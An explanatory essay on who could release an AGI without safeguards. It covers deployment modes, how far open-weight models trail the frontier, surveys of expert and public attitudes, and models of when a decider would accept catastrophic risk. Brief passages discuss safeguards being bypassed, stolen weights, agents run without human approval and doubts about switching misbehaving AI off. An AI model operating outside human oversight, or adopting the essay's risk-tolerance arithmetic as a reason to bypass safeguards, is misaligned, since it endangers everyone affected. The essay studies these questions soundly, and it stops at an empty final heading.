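# Who would release an unrestricted AGI, and what decides whether powerful AI is deployed without safeguards

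## What counts as releasing an unrestricted AGI, and who could do it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as reasoning, planning, programming and learning a new job. Developers surround today's strongest AI models with safeguards, meaning anything that limits what a system will do or who can use it. An unrestricted release would make an AGI available, or set it running, with no working safeguards. The system's skills could also be used to do a good deal of harm, and a single company or person might make the decision to release it for everyone else. Nobody has yet released a system that experts agree is an AGI, so the evidence on how people would decide comes from weaker models, surveys and experiments, and other dangerous technologies.

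### When a system is an AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Definitions since then have mostly differed in what they measure systems against. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Burnell and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind, instead propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and gives AGI scores of 27% to GPT-4 and 57% to GPT-5, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken.

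These differences became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, announced the "AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. The computer scientist Toby Walsh disagreed, telling Information Age that an eight-year-old could surely do some trivial things that Astra can't (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to settle the question. When reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract (it once did, in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

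There will probably be no agreed moment when someone knowingly has the first AGI and must decide whether to release it. A developer could release an AGI believing it to be an ordinary product, or call a system AGI when it falls well short. A system's capabilities matter more for safety than its label. Developers' safety frameworks (published rules on which safeguards a model needs before use or release) already tie safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities.

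### Four meanings of "unrestricted"

Developers apply safeguards at several stages. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, block harmful inputs and outputs once the model is in a product, and monitor how people use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers combine these safeguards because each one can fail, and another may catch what it misses. In tests of models released up to mid-2025, skilled attackers who had ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time. Imperfect safeguards still stop careless users and slow down determined ones, and an unrestricted release would lack even this protection.

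People who call a system "unrestricted" may mean any of four things.

People who call an AGI unrestricted may mean that it refuses nothing. It would then put as much effort into helping someone break into a hospital's network as into helping them with a spreadsheet.

They may mean that nobody monitors how the model is used. The model might still refuse the worst requests, but no one would notice a user who kept trying until it gave in, or be able to close that user's account.

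"Unrestricted" may mean that an AGI acts without human approval. This concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a bank account. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an agent's actions before it takes them. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, says this is often impractical because some decisions come too fast for a person to check, and people who do check tend to trust the machine more than they should. Agents that run without step-by-step approval can still have an off switch. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from more than 100 contributors, treats the ability to interrupt an agent and human oversight of it as separate principles.

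Or they may mean that the release can't be undone. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one that thousands of strangers have copied.

These four properties often occur separately. A chatbot that refuses nothing may run on a server where staff read the logs and can shut it down. An agent inside a company may keep all its trained refusals and still run overnight without anyone approving its actions. Someone who objects to refusals as censorship might be appalled by an AGI acting on its own authority, so support for one kind of unrestricted release is weak evidence of support for the others.

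### What each way of deploying leaves in place

Much depends on where the model runs. Its "weights" are the learned numbers that make it work, and whoever holds them can run it.

In internal deployment, both the weights and the users stay inside the company. This is easy to overlook because nothing is released in the everyday sense, but a company can set an AGI to work on its own research and computers long before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use is "upstream" of public release because it shapes which products come later and how soon. It is uncertain whether the law covers internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover it. A court might adopt that reading, but it would help only if regulators knew which systems existed. *Internal Deployment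 Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that they mostly can't know, and that companies may also be able to describe a working internal system as exempt "research".

The familiar way to release a model is to let people use it on the company's servers, through an app or a programming interface that other software can call. The company keeps the weights, sees the requests and can ban a user or withdraw the model.

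Staged release is a cautious version of this, in which a few users get access first and others follow as evidence of safety comes in. The stages can be short. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited number of organisations, with ordinary subscribers due to follow within days, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). A few days is long enough to catch a glaring fault, but probably too short to find much else.

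The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that monitoring, filters and user bans all depend on control over access, which the developer permanently loses on publication. Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard, since a model can't easily repeat what it never learned. But it suits an AGI poorly, because an AGI by definition has to be good at nearly everything.

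| Way of deploying | Trained refusals | Monitoring and filters | Human approval of actions | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Company decides | Company decides, usually with no outside check | Company decides | Yes |
| Company's servers | Stay, though some users get round them | Stay | Company and customer decide between them | Yes |
| Staged release | Stay | Stay, with some time to fix faults | Company and customer decide between them | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
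| Open weights | User can remove them | Only what the user chooses to install | User decides | No |

Releasing open weights is the only form of deployment that is irreversible by design, and the only one that lets anyone who downloads the model make all the other choices about safeguards. Internal deployment is the least visible form. An AGI could run internally with no refusals, monitoring or human approval, and the public might hear of it only if something went wrong.

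### Who could do it

Few people have everything needed to release or run an AGI: its weights, enough computing power, some skill and, unless they are willing to break the law, a legal basis for doing so.

Frontier companies, which develop the strongest models, come closest to being able to release an unrestricted AGI. They have the weights before anyone else, along with the machines and staff. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks. As of August 2026, it did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

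Open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai in China or Meta in the United States, have much the same resources on a smaller scale. But they normally publish their models' weights, which is irreversible, so they would need a special decision only to hold a model back.

People who modify open models can get the weights for free, but running the modified model is harder. The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up lists 64 or more specialised AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download such a model can't run it at home. On the capability index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below.

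This barrier mostly delays people. They can rent computing power cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Small models are also improving. Those that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year earlier or less, according to an August 2025 finding listed on the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

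Insiders and thieves could get hold of a closed model without its owner's consent. An employee might copy the weights or turn off the controls on a system already running. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights, but Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. They add that a thief would lack a company's commercial, legal and reputational reasons to be careful. Thieves would also need machines to run the stolen model, and for a frontier model probably only a state or a well-funded gang would have them.

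Governments could pay for an AGI, order a company to hand one over, or steal one from a rival. They are also the only actors on this list that can make their own actions legal. A government would have little reason to give its AGI away, so the more likely danger is that it would secretly use the AGI without restrictions. For instance, an army might let the AGI act without human approval to gain speed.

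### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The number of actors who could decide whether to release an unrestricted AGI depends heavily on how long a frontier company's lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lead by taking each open model's score and counting back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

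Other measures mostly give longer gaps, and the gap varies with what is tested. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on general capability in May 2026, but six to seven months on cyber skills in October. AISI, also testing cyber skills, found four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Whether the test questions are public may also matter, since developers can train on public ones, knowingly or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

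In late 2026 the gap is roughly three to seven months, perhaps more on tests that nobody could have prepared for. These figures compare only public models. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing system may be longer by an unknown amount.

If the gap held for an AGI, only a handful of companies could choose whether to release an unrestricted one for some months, and after that a great many people could. The gap could widen if the AGI sped up its owner's research or if open-weight developers stopped publishing. Still, it would be unwise to count on a long period in which only a few careful organisations are able to act.

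### Able, willing, and convinced that it is safe

The ability to release an AGI depends on having the weights, machines and skill. Willingness is separate and easy to misread, because people in quite different states of mind can take the same action.

Suppose three people publish the weights of the same powerful model. The first has tested it and sincerely believes it is harmless. The second thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe but publishes it anyway, for money, fame or the good the model might do. The third hopes for the catastrophe. The three releases look the same from the outside and would do the same damage if the model is dangerous. But better evidence of danger might stop the first person. It would do little to stop the second, who has already accepted the risk and would need different incentives. It might encourage the third, who would stop only if they lacked the means.

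A common in-between case is the person who agrees that the model is dangerous but thinks releasing it changes nothing, because something similar is already available. Bengio and colleagues call the extra danger from one release its "marginal risk" and warn that small increases can add up to a large one, so a person who reasons this way accepts a risk without noticing it.

A release on its own, then, shows that somebody was able to do it and chose to. It doesn't show that they accepted a disaster, and a decision to hold back doesn't show that they feared one, since they may only have been protecting a product. Among people who are able to release an AGI, these are the main things that might make one willing and another not:

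- the private share of the loss, meaning how much of a disaster's cost would fall on the person deciding
- what they believe, both about how likely a disaster is and about whether AI ought to be restrained at all
- competition, if a rival seems about to release something similar
- how many others are able to act, since it may take only one
- the laws, owners and colleagues that stand between a decision and its execution

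## What do AI researchers and the public say they would accept?

Researchers do not appear to have published any survey that directly asked people whether they would release or run an unrestricted AGI. They have instead asked what AI companies ought to do, how soon anyone should build AGI, how likely a catastrophe is, and what companies will probably do with a very capable model. The answers are fairly good evidence of what people approve of, but much weaker evidence of what someone would do if they had the model's weights.

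### What specialists think companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports the survey that comes closest to this question. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 specialists in AI safety and governance to rate statements about what companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should do. Fifty-one replied, about half of them employees of such companies. One statement was that the companies should not open-source a powerful model (roughly, publish its weights) "unless they can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe". Forty-three respondents agreed, most of them strongly, and seven disagreed.

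That is 84% in favour of restraint, but the word "unless" let respondents decide for themselves how much safety is sufficient. Someone who believes their own model is harmless could agree with the statement and still publish the model. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so it's also hard to know what the seven meant. They may have been willing to see dangerous models published, or they may have thought that nobody can "demonstrate" the safety of any software.

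Support fell as the statements became more specific. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should place some safety restrictions on powerful models, and nobody disagreed. Staged release had 92% support, and offering powerful models only through a programming interface had 76%, even though that statement was only that companies should "strongly consider" it. Only 57% of those who answered agreed that companies should not deploy a model much more capable than any existing one, and 16% disagreed, the most disagreement with any of the 50 statements. An AGI could easily be such a model. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement throughout, which seems right.

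They also chose the sample by hand, mostly from people who had worked on AI safety and governance, and acknowledge a bias towards experts they already knew. These people are more likely than most AI experts to favour caution.

### What the wider field thinks

AI researchers in general are more divided. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies to a survey emailed in June and July 2024 to almost 100,000 researchers who had written AI preprints. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source. About four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

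The statement about speed didn't mention safeguards, so some of the 29% may want fast development with strict safeguards rather than an unrestricted AGI. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and they were significantly more likely to want AI as quickly as possible. They may see no point in slowing down if the outcome is fixed, though O'Donovan and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

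They also asked respondents to name their biggest worry about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. About 11% named malicious use and 10% misuse. But researchers generally don't rule out extinction when asked how likely it is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that in a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

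These results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* called the AI Impacts survey's framing alarmist, and O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for a probability, as the survey did, treats them as prophets and hides how unsure they are.

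Estimating a risk is different from deciding to accept it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer to measuring acceptance by asking 111 AI experts when "we" should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Most AI safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Academics disagreed among themselves, as did people from industry.

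Whether people wanted AGI was correlated with whether they thought they could stop an AI that misbehaved. Field asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. People familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, were also less likely to agree with the statement. Among them, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

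This suggests that many people who are keen on building AGI quickly believe it will be controllable and are not knowingly accepting a disaster, so better evidence of danger might change their minds. But Field also gave each participant a short text to read, usually one arguing that advanced technology is dangerous, and it barely changed their answers. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, though. It's also possible that wanting AGI soon leads people to believe in the off switch, because they find the belief comfortable. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

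Few surveys have asked how much risk would be too much. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% put AGI first. We don't know what balance the 77% would find acceptable, so we can't tell whether they would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe.

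*Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what chance of doom would make it unacceptable to develop AGI. The median answer was 1%. If AI researchers shared this limit, their own median estimate of 5% would be well over it. Only a handful of people answered, on a site whose users tend to take AI risk seriously, and one commenter complained that many of the questions seemed "seriously confused". The poll is useful mainly as an example of what to ask.

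### What researchers expect companies to do

Another approach is to ask people what they expect others to do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. They asked what organisations would do with an AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected them to release it to the public. The other six thought it would depend, for instance on the company. (In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use. They don't explain how the two counts fit together.)

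The interviewees expected secrecy mostly for commercial reasons. In 12 interviews they mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors, and in 10 that a company with a limited number of chips might gain more by using them for its own research than by serving customers. The fear that dangerous capabilities would spread came up in only six. But in 10 interviews they argued that companies would release the system because they need revenue and investors.

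A company that keeps an AGI to itself for these reasons has no particular motive to restrict it. One professor predicted that when AI can carry out a whole research project, people will be the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Such an AGI would be unrestricted in that it could act without human approval, though no one outside the company could use it.

Twenty of the 25 also called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so many of them expected companies to go ahead with something they themselves considered very dangerous. A researcher who forecasts what companies will do hasn't agreed to take part. But people may be franker about their industry than about themselves, so these forecasts are probably better evidence of what will happen than a list of things companies "should" do.

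### What the public thinks

Members of the public can't release an AGI, but they vote for the people who write the rules, and a few of them will download and alter open-weight models.

The public is less enthusiastic about AI than researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 official survey. They also describe a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share of the public. People who see both have a reason to release a powerful system and a reason not to, so they are the hardest to predict. A 2025 Pew Research Center study, which O'Donovan and colleagues also cite, found that experts and the American public both wanted more regulation.

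Several American polls asked more pointed questions in 2023, though opinion may have moved a good deal since then as AI improved. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours AI regulation, found that 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose one. In *Attitudes toward artificial general intelligence*, a survey repeated from 2021 to 2023, American adults agreed more strongly that AGI was possible than that anyone should build it. In a poll of voters reported by PC Gamer, 63% wanted government legislation to prevent superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

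These polls don't show that the public has firmly decided against powerful AI. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question before, and whoever is asking can easily sway such people.

### How the wording moves the answers

Question wording modestly affects support for a pause. YouGov polls found support between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in terms it considered more neutral and found 51%. The majority finding is fairly robust because it held under both wordings, but the change lowered support by seven to ten points.

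The choice of answers matters more. When AIPI offered a choice between slowing down and speeding up, 72% chose slowing down. The AIMS survey, also of Americans and from the same year, let people say that the current pace was fine or that they weren't sure. Only 49% said that development was too fast, while 30% were content with the pace and 19% were unsure. Evidently, many people who choose "slow down" when they have few options are not very worried.

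Answers vary most on questions about open release. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* and a survey by OpenUK, which promotes open technology, came out within weeks of each other in 2023 and seem to show opposite results.

| Who asked whom | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, American voters, September 2023 | Open-sourcing powerful AI models | 23% in favour, 47% against |
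| OpenUK, business professionals, October 2023 | Whether language models should be open | 75% in favour |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers, mid-2024 | Whether advanced AI models should be open source | Most in favour |
| Schuett and colleagues, safety and governance experts, spring 2023 | Not open-sourcing powerful models without showing that it is safe | 84% in favour |

Some of the spread in answers comes from differences between the groups surveyed. But the same person could consistently support open language models and oppose publishing a powerful model that might be unsafe. "Open" suggests transparency and competition, while "powerful" suggests danger. A survey that avoided both words and described the model and what could go wrong might produce different results from either.

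People accept a benefit even more readily when it has no drawbacks. The newsletter post *My hobby* reports a survey that asked Americans whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, assuming they could change their minds at any time. Sixty-six percent said yes and 14% said no. This doesn't show support for building AGI, even though some people hope AGI would bring very long lives. Unlike the choice in the question, an open release of AGI would have an uncertain benefit, endanger everyone and be impossible to reverse. A follow-up survey could test how many of the 66% would still say yes if the choice carried a 5% chance that everybody dies.

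Who responds to a survey can matter more than any of this. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was about 50%, ten times the median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the figure somewhat, but people who attend such a talk are not a representative sample of the public.

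They also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as other pollsters. Seventy percent of American voters agreed in 2023, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the audience before Soares spoke. Self-selection affects the larger surveys too, since fewer than one in ten of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed their survey.

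### The gap between saying and doing

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. The two often differ because people don't have to give anything up to state a preference. A researcher can strongly agree with a safety rule in a survey without losing a bonus, a paper or a lead over a competitor.

In the 2023 expert survey, employees of the AI companies agreed with the 50 safety practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Yet when Schuett and colleagues looked at public information, they found no sign that the companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, all of which their respondents had endorsed. The employees answered for themselves and most couldn't have set up such bodies, so opinions inside a company are a poor guide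 to its behaviour. Participants at a workshop held alongside the survey named some of the obstacles: a company may give up profit for safety only if its competitors do the same, and it may fear that a less responsible developer will build powerful AI first.

Individuals can show the same gap. In *Polls on de/accelerating AI*, another Effective Altruism Forum poll, from August 2025, about 5% of 39 voters wanted to accelerate AI, and only in a safer American lab. None chose the options for accelerating AI everywhere without regulation. But of the 27 people who answered a question about personal conduct, at least two thirds thought it was acceptable to work at an AI lab, and about half of these were comfortable with work that makes AI more capable. These views are compatible, since a person may think that one more employee changes very little. Someone deciding whether to publish a model could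 reason the same way when several similar ones are already online.

People may also overstate their willingness to release an AGI. Someone who says in an anonymous poll that they would release one immediately risks nothing by saying so, and might feel quite differently if they had to consider their legal liability and their own children's safety. We should expect surveys to understate willingness among people who want to look responsible and overstate it among people who want to look bold. It's unclear which error is larger.

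If a release needs only one person, the few people with extreme views matter much more than the typical person, and small surveys can easily miss them. When nobody in a random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the true share who would give it could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. None of the 51 experts disagreed with placing safety restrictions on powerful models, but even if they had been a random sample, up to about 6% of such experts could disagree.

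### A survey that would measure willingness better

A better survey would give the respondent a specific decision to make, such as: "You hold the only copy of a model that can do almost any job as well as a skilled person. Independent testers estimate a 1% chance that publishing it without safeguards would kill at least a million people. A rival will probably publish something similar in six months. Do you publish it?"

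The researchers would then vary the details at random. The stated risk might be 0.01%, 1%, 5% or 20%, and the benefit might be a fortune for the respondent or a cure for a common cancer. There might be a rival six days away or no rival. "Without safeguards" might mean anything from a model that refuses nothing to one that nobody can withdraw. Random assignment would let the researchers measure how each detail affects the answers, which existing surveys can't separate from differences between respondents.

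Stating the risk in the question would also separate people's willingness to accept a risk from their beliefs about how large it is. Suppose 60% of respondents would publish at a risk of 0.01%, 15% at 1% and 4% at 20%. Evidence of danger could then stop most of the 60%, but the 4% would go ahead regardless. Researchers should also ask what each person thinks the real risk is, since someone who would refuse at 5% may be quite sure that the true figure is zero.

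Researchers would need to check the 4% carefully, because in any large survey a few people click at random or answer as a joke, and they could easily outnumber the people who mean it. Researchers could include a question that no honest person would answer yes to, and use the number who do to estimate how many answers aren't sincere. They could also ask the main question again a month later in different words, and interview those who say yes both times.

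Pollsters could get franker answers with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see four ordinary statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I would publish a powerful model that I believed to be dangerous". If the averages were 2.0 and 2.1, about 10% would accept the extra statement, without anyone having admitted to it individually. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points, so the method could reveal a common attitude that people are ashamed of but not a rare one.

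A survey of a national sample would include almost nobody able to release an AGI. A more useful survey would recruit people who train frontier models, sit on the boards of AI companies, advise ministers or publish altered versions of open-weight models, and would report each group separately. Many would decline to take part, and those with the most to hide would probably decline most often.

Finally, the researchers could test whether people act as they say they would. In a simple experiment, ten people each receive $20, and any of them can press a button that earns them another $50 but has a 5% chance of wiping out everyone's money. Losing $20 is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the experiment would record a choice with real consequences. Researchers could also ask people who modify open-weight models what they would refuse to publish, then compare their answers with what they had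 published a year later.

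## When does release look worth the risk to the person deciding?

In a game where each player has $20, anyone can press a button that pays them $50 but has a 5% chance of wiping out everyone's money. The person who presses it expects to gain $47.50 and to lose $1, which is 5% of their own $20. With ten players, the whole group expects to lose $10, so pressing still raises the group's expected total. With a hundred players, the group expects to lose $100, so pressing lowers that total, but the person pressing still expects to lose only $1.

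### The rule for a single decider

The same arithmetic applies to someone who could release an AGI, if we leave out rivals for now. Going ahead pays for them when

expected gain > *p* × *s* × *L*

where *p* is the probability of disaster, *L* is everything the disaster would cost the world, and *s* is the private share of the loss, the fraction that falls on the decider. With a hundred players at the button, *s* is 1%.

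Suppose a company expects to earn $5 billion by releasing an AGI without safeguards, and the world as a whole, including the company, expects to gain $50 billion. The release also has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The company can't lose more than it owns, say $100 billion, which is 1% of the damage. Its expected loss is therefore only $2 billion, so it goes ahead, even though the world's expected loss is $200 billion. With these numbers, the company comes out ahead on average at any risk below 5%, but the world does so only if the risk is below 0.5%.

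Safeguards also look like a waste of money to a company that would bear only a small share of the harm. Monitoring and filters might cut the risk from 2% to 1% but cost the company $2 billion in sales. If they reduced expected losses by $100 billion for the world but only $1 billion for the company, the company would do better without them.

When a firm doesn't bear all the damage it does to society, economists call the rest an externality. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) found in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that such firms adopt dangerous new technologies inefficiently. The usual remedy is to make firms pay for the damage, but this can't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to sue. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, pointed out that developers could earn trillions of dollars from an AI that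 automates the economy, and would never be held accountable if it killed everyone.

One way around this is to collect the money in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models rival developers, proposes a deposit that a developer would forfeit if, for example, it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The larger the deposit, the more valuable an AGI has to be before deploying it is worthwhile. But the deposit might have to be enormous. If the company above lost its deposit whenever disaster struck, it would have to deposit $900 billion to lower its limit from 5% to the world's 0.5%.

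Someone who releases an AGI that causes extinction would die too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a typical American. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. A very rich founder might value their own life a hundred times as highly, but avoiding the same risk would then be worth $10 million to them, far less than a large stake in a successful AI company could earn.

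### Someone who counts only their own years

Money may matter less to some deciders than the hope that AGI will cure ageing. Take someone who cares only about how long they live. They have *L*₀ years left without AGI and *L*₁ if it succeeds, and failure kills them at once. Releasing the AGI gives them (1 − *p*) × *L*₁ years on average, which is more than *L*₀ when

*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

With 40 years left and 1,000 on offer, they would accept any risk below 96%.

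The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the same calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old today. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, so launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The limit is still 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, and 67% if it also makes life twice as good.

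People with less time left have more reason to hurry. If AGI adds 20 years, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, and someone with 60 years left only 25%. Bostrom adds that the poor and the miserable also have less to lose.

But even a person who would accept a 96% risk has a strong reason to keep the safeguards. With 1,000 years of life at stake, a safeguard that cuts the risk by one percentage point adds ten years to their expected life, so they might accept considerable expense to keep it. A high tolerance for risk therefore doesn't by itself make anyone willing to release an AGI without restrictions. People are more likely to be willing if they would personally bear only a small share of the loss.

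### What brings the limit down

The 97% figure also depends on the choice being now or never. If the decider can wait while researchers make the system safer, waiting another year is better if that year's work lowers the risk enough to outweigh the harm of the delay.

In Bostrom's model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before AGI arrives. Suppose safety work cuts the risk of disaster by a tenth each year. At a risk of 20%, a year's wait lowers it by about two percentage points. The wait also costs about two points, because there is a 2.5% chance of dying first and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of going well. So the limit should be close to 20%. The exact condition for launching now is

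*p* < (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AGI and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. This gives 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, the limit is about 3%, and if it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, 69%. Someone whose AGI is over the limit should wait until the risk has fallen to it. At a tenth a year, starting from 50%, that takes a little over nine years.

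Even the 19% is probably too high. Bostrom gets the yearly 2.5% by assuming that death is equally likely in each of 40 remaining years, but most of those deaths are decades away. He also gives 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% in the formula lowers the limit for launching now to about 6%.

The limit also falls if the person values distant years less than near ones. With a discount of 3% per year, the now-or-never limit for 40 versus 1,000 years drops from 96% to 44%.

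Each extra year may also be worth less than the one before. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, even though their expected remaining life would be the same. If *u* is the value a person puts on a given number of years, and death counts as zero, the limit on the risk of death they should accept is 1 − *u*(*L*₀)/*u*(*L*₁). If value rises with years to the power 0.74, a mild curve from health economics, the limit for 40 and 1,000 years only falls to 91%. But someone who thinks 1,000 years would be just twice as good as 40 should accept at most a 50% risk, and someone who thinks it would be a tenth better should accept at most 9%.

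Combining these adjustments doesn't always make much difference once waiting is possible. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case with the mild curve, a 3% discount and life twice as good after AGI. If safety work again cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone starting from a risk of 50% or more should still launch when the risk falls to about 21%.

Caring about future generations can matter far more. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people can partly insure themselves against their own death by having children, but children are no insurance against extinction. Let *F* be the value a person puts on humanity's future, measured in years of their own life, and suppose that AGI could destroy this future but not improve it. Their limit becomes

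*p* < (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ + *F*)

The limit on acceptable risk is 9% if the person deciding values humanity's future as much as 10,000 years of their own life, and about 0.1% if they value it as much as a million.

AGI might improve humanity's future, for instance by preventing wars and pandemics. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. For similar reasons, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2%, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter".

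*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of human extinction, the cumulative risk would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

### Growth against extinction

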